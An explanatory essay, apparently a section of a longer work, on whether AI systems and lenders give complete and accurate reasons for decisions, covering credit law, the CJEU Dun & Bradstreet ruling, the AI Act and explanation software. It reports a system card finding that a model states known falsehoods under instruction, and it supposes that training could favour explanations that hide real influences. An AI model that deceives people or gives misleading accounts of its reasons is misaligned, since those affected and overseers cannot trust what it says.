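OpenAI has started showing advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Goodie, a marketing company, it places them below the answer, and its head of global ads describes the principles as "answer independence, privacy, and user control". If the advertisements do not affect the answers, an explanation can leave out the advertiser and still be complete. Outsiders could check whether they do with a version of the hint test, by asking the same questions with and without the advertisement and comparing the answers. The flight experiments put the sponsor into the model's instructions, so they do not show that OpenAI breaks its promise of independence.

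Companies may also disclose something to the public but not to the person it affects. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for its Claude Fable 5 model, a 319-page report on the model's testing and safeguards, described new measures that made the model less effective at helping people develop rival AI systems. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that users would not be told when this happened. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic added a note that it had updated these safeguards and its description of them. Under the original policy, a user who got a poor answer could have learned about the measures only by finding the right page of the report, and she still could not have known whether they had affected her answer.

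Instructions can lead to false statements as well as omissions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". When it judges the harm to be low, it more often than those models follows instructions to state things it knows to be false. The flight assistants did not misstate facts when their instructions merely favoured a sponsor, but a model may do so if a deployer tells it to.

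### Omission without intent

Carson's definition of deception requires intent, though Chisholm and Feehan's does not, and whether a language model can intend anything is contested. This question often does not matter in the flight example, because the booking company has intentions. If the company tells a model to favour sponsors and knows that the replies present the choice as impartial, it is deceiving its customers whether or not the model has intentions.

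The lender's model is a harder case, because nobody told it to hide the postcode. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer. If people prefer tidy reasons to awkward ones, this training could favour explanations that omit awkward influences, although no developer wanted that. In Carson's terms, the resulting letter misleads Alice without deceiving her. On Klenk's view, its function could still make it manipulative if training selected that style of explanation for how people react to it rather than for what it reveals.

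A lender can test whether its model's explanations leave out factors that changed the decision. Suppose it takes 1,000 applications that the model refused, changes only the postcode and finds that 100 of the refusals become approvals. It then reads the original explanations for those 100 and finds that 90 never mention the address. The lender was sending misleading letters by accident before the test, but if it keeps sending them afterwards, it is doing so knowingly.

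## What the law requires decision makers to say

A lender that keeps sending letters it knows are misleading may be breaking the law, depending on where Alice lives. The American rules against half-truths would not help her much, because a company can comply with them by giving no reasons. Rules on credit and automated decisions instead require the decision maker to give reasons. They differ in how strictly they require the stated reason to be the real one, and in how much they allow the decision maker to leave out.

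### Principal reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them of their right to request those reasons. A court decision on Law.co quotes the Senate committee's argument that lenders will refrain from discriminating only if they know they must explain their decisions. The committee also wanted to educate applicants, who until then might hear only that they did not meet a lender's standards, which is almost exactly the empty explanation that Alice's lender considered sending.

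Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, interprets them officially in *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of a car. A lender therefore may not replace a strange reason with a more plausible one. If software passes an application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment.

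A lender would also break this rule if it took its reasons from the surrogate model based on applicants' bank branch. That surrogate had perfect fidelity, but the lender's real system never scored the branch, so giving it as a reason would be unlawful.

Regulation B is less strict about completeness. A lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, but it doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had not lived at her address for long enough. The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. Barocas and colleagues note that only a separate law on credit reports makes four a hard limit, but that lenders observe it in practice.

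Lenders also have some freedom in how they identify the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. In Alice's case, these two comparisons gave different main reasons for the refusal.

If Alice's lender were American, it could hardly leave out her postcode, which is one of her two largest shortfalls whether she is compared with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Telling her only that her income was too low would not be enough. In the second comparison, income would not even be a principal reason, since she scored above that group's average for it. A lender that wanted to hide the postcode could use the first comparison and argue that income was the only principal reason, but that argument looks weak because the postcode lost her 4 points and she missed the pass mark by 3.

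A lawful letter could therefore read, "Income; location of residence; time in current job." Alice would learn that her address counted, and could ask which address the lender had on file. She would not learn that the pass mark was 10, that €15,000 more income would have been enough, or that she would have got the loan at an unlisted address.

The exact wording also matters because lenders often choose reasons from a checklist on a sample form. Under Appendix C of the regulation (August 2026 version, reproduced by CustomsMobile), ticking the closest item is not enough if the lender did not use that factor. For example, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". By the same logic, Alice's lender could not tick "length of residence" just because the form had no box for a list of postcodes.

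The custom of giving four reasons works well for a rule with three inputs, but less well for complex models. Suppose a system with 200 inputs scores an applicant 20 points below the average for people who only just passed. The lender names her four largest shortfalls, which are 3, 2, 2 and 1 points and account for 8 of the 20. Five other inputs describe her neighbourhood, such as house prices and local unemployment, and each accounts for 0.8 points. Together they account for 4 points, more than any reason in the letter, but the letter mentions none of them. The official interpretation has no rule about grouping related factors, so a lender could hide the influence of an address by dividing it among enough inputs.

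### The withdrawn guidance on algorithms

The CFPB used to have guidance on this kind of system. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders who based credit decisions on complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) indicated that such lenders would have to add their own reasons if none on the sample checklist was accurate. According to the National Law Review, many lenders had adopted new kinds of data but still chose the closest of the checklist's 23 reasons, even when none was accurate.

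The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents it withdrew together. The law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* explains that, under the policy behind the withdrawal, even lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance.

The withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit statement that the rules cover complex algorithms, but it left the duties in place. Regulation B and its official interpretation still require lenders to state their actual reasons, and neither makes an exception for AI. The warning about checklists also remains in Appendix C. A lender that gave a false reason could not defend itself by pointing to the withdrawal, but it might now consider enforcement less likely.

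### What an American applicant can do with a true reason

A rule has a disparate impact when it mentions no protected group but harms one disproportionately. The lender's postcode list would have this effect if most people in the listed postcodes belonged to an ethnic minority, even if the lender adopted the list only because it predicted unpaid loans. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the provisions supporting disparate-impact claims from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the change.

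An applicant can still sue a lender for deliberate discrimination, but cannot tell from the words "location of residence" in a letter whether the lender intended to discriminate. A true reason has therefore become less useful to applicants under federal credit law, although the lender's duty to give it has not changed.

Some states offer more protection. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact in 2025. That year, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student lender, partly over AI models that could have disproportionately harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. California has gone beyond credit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state's new duties for businesses that use automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027.

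### A refused phone contract in Austria

The leading European case began when a mobile operator refused to let an Austrian customer, whom the courts call CK, take out or extend a phone contract for €10 a month. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that rates people's credit, had assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy. The dispute reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gave its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

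CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people who face automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". She could demand this from the firm that scored her as well as from the phone company, because the CJEU had already ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

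Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This was barely informative. The information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain its logic. The firm went to court, claiming that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then told CK nothing more. When she asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city decided that the firm had already done enough.

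CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

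The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes accuracy part of the duty. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the firm had described to her, the firm had to explain the difference. The court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them.

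The court asked for less detail than the expert did. It held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the firm had used, however complicated the system was. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data, which is a counterfactual explanation.

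That suggestion could cause trouble if lenders read it in isolation. "With €15,000 more you would have qualified" shows Alice how different data would have changed the result, but it conceals the postcode penalty. She must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used, so the lender would at least have to mention her address. The full calculation should easily satisfy the judgment. It contains a formula, but Alice can work it out by hand.

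A firm can no longer refuse to answer just by claiming that the information includes a trade secret or other people's personal data. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

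Courts have begun to apply the judgment. Rijo reports that on 28 May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a compliant explanation. The judgment also casts doubt on some earlier decisions. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had thought it enough to disclose each factor's general weight across all cases. From such a list, Alice could learn how much postcodes matter on average, but not whether hers decided her case. But the CJEU described the right as covering the result as well as the mechanism.

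### The credit directive and the AI Act

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear and comprehensible explanation. This must cover the logic and risks of the processing as well as its significance and effects on the decision. The directive applies even when automated processing is only part of the assessment, whereas the GDPR's rules concern decisions based solely on such processing. A lender therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal.

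Górski points out that the directive doesn't define the "logic" of a system. The word could mean anything from the fact that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. The GDPR uses similar language, so he treats it as an important guide to the directive. The judgment in CK's case should settle some of the uncertainty.

The directive also restricts what lenders may consider. They must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". It is doubtful that this includes a list of postcodes. If Alice's lender truthfully tells her that it deducted points for her address, it may be admitting that it should not have done so. The disclosure is therefore more useful to her than to an American applicant, but the lender also has a stronger motive to hide the penalty.

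Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a similar right for people affected by many other high-risk AI systems. If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that people refused credit have to rely on the directive, so Article 86 will probably matter more to others, such as job applicants.

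The phrase "main elements" raises the same difficulty as the "main parameters" of online advertisements, because the deployer will usually decide which elements are main. The AI Act originally made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since amended the timetable for high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article will need to check the amended text first.

### What the Uber fine was for

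The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* names two articles of the GDPR as legal grounds for the fine. Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement, and Article 13 lists the information that a company must provide when it collects someone's data.

Article 13 requires general information in advance. The fine was not based on Article 15, which CK used to demand an explanation of her own case. Even if Uber had given every driver a perfect general notice, a suspended driver would still not have known which trips had made Uber suspect him of fraud.

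The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) states that no human took part in Uber's deactivations. It also mentions a €10 million fine that Uber received in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers. The new fine is more than 80 times as large, which suggests that companies are fined much less when they only fail to inform people than when they automate decisions unlawfully, though two fines on one company are thin evidence. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

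### Can explanation software meet these duties?

Deployers of complex models will probably try to comply by using standard explanation software. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten methods with the Act's requirements. On their reading of Article 86, an explanation must name all the inputs that influenced the output and no others. It must also be short and stable, so that similar cases get similar explanations. Resistance to deliberate manipulation is a partial requirement.

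They gave each method marks out of 5 for these properties and converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1.

Score = (accuracy + robustness + brevity) ÷ 3

Robustness combines stability with resistance to manipulation, which counts half as much. Anchors, for example, received 1 for stability and 3 for resistance, so its robustness is (1 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 1.5 = 1.67 out of 5, or 0.33. The marks and formula give these results for four of the methods.

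| Method | Accuracy | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP came first among the ten methods, but the scores are judgements based on published research. They began as ChatGPT estimates, all of which the researchers changed, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's full marks for accuracy are also hard to reconcile with the altered models for which it named a harmless input instead of race or sex.

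Sovrano and colleagues think that Article 86 does not require completeness, which they define as covering the model's full rationale. This seems to conflict with their view that an explanation may leave out only irrelevant inputs. The two views could both hold if the deployer must name every input that mattered but need not explain how the inputs combined. That would resemble Regulation B without the custom of giving four reasons. But if 200 inputs each mattered a little, a short explanation would have to omit some, and Article 86 contains no rule for choosing which.

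### Górski's case for justification

Górski argues that consumers need a justification more than a technical explanation. He draws on the philosophy of science, which distinguishes how someone arrived at a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A judge's intuitions may influence her ruling, but people expect her to explain it by setting out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, not by describing her brain activity. If she relies on an expert, she can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

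He supports this with studies in which people, including lawyers, were unsure how to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP. He adds that banks use interpretable models mainly to help their own staff improve the models.

The full calculation might show Alice that she lost 4 points because her postcode is on the lender's list, but she would need a justification to learn why anyone should lose points for a postcode. The lender would have to say, for instance, that borrowers in listed postcodes fail to repay 12% of loans, compared with 4% elsewhere, and argue that the directive allows it to use this information. Alice could then dispute the figures or the legal argument. Under EU guidelines that Górski quotes, firms should already say why they consider the data pertinent, whereas Regulation B does not require lenders to explain why a factor counted.

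A justification can be sound without being the real reason for a decision. The lender could point to Alice's income of €40,000, the size of the loan and its duty to lend responsibly. These points might all be true and might make a reasonable case for refusing her, yet she would have got the loan at another address. Górski's comparison with judges makes the problem worse, because he accepts that the reasons in a ruling may differ from what influenced the judge. Judges at least hear both sides before they decide, and a higher court can reconsider the case from the same evidence. A lender's justification should therefore accompany the actual reasons and never replace them, which is also the natural reading of the CJEU's phrase "actually applied".

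### Who can check the explanation

All four sets of rules protect accuracy better than completeness.

| Rule | Must the stated reason be the real one? | What may the decision maker leave out? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Yes, explicitly | Lesser factors, and how or why any factor counted |
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | Yes, explicitly | The full algorithm and the details of each step |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, by implication | Unclear, because "logic" has no definition |
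| Article 86 of the AI Act | Yes, by implication | Anything beyond the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these legal requirements gives Alice a reliable way to find out whether her lender has complied. CK could see that something was wrong only because the firm's explanation contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent her a low score and an invented reason, the explanation would have matched the refusal, and she would have had no obvious sign that the reason was false.

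The Vienna court warned that the right to an explanation would be useless if firms could give incorrect information and nobody could check it. The expert's list of other scores would have made a check possible, and a similar list would expose a lender that lied to Alice about its pass mark. The CJEU did not give applicants a general right to such a list, but regulators and courts can examine other people's data and decide how much the applicant may see.

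Alice can check her details herself, because the GDPR entitles her to a copy of the data the lender holds about her. She would find an old address there if she thought to look for one.

Testing the rest requires access to the system. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a lender, and Górski notes that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see source code. An authority that ran the lender's system with a different postcode could equally well catch a false statement about Alice's address or a failure to mention it.

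American regulators will have less evidence about the reasons lenders give for refusing business loans. A 2023 rule would have required lenders to report why they refused small businesses. Those reports could have exposed a lender that gave almost every refused applicant the same reason. The 2026 version no longer requires lenders to report denial reasons, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

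Relying on complaints is slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's judgment. It also misses the applicants who are most misled, because someone who believes a misleading explanation has no reason to complain. Regulators could test a random sample of refusal letters. As with cherry-picked explanations, a few dozen would probably be enough to expose a lender that often left out the deciding factor.
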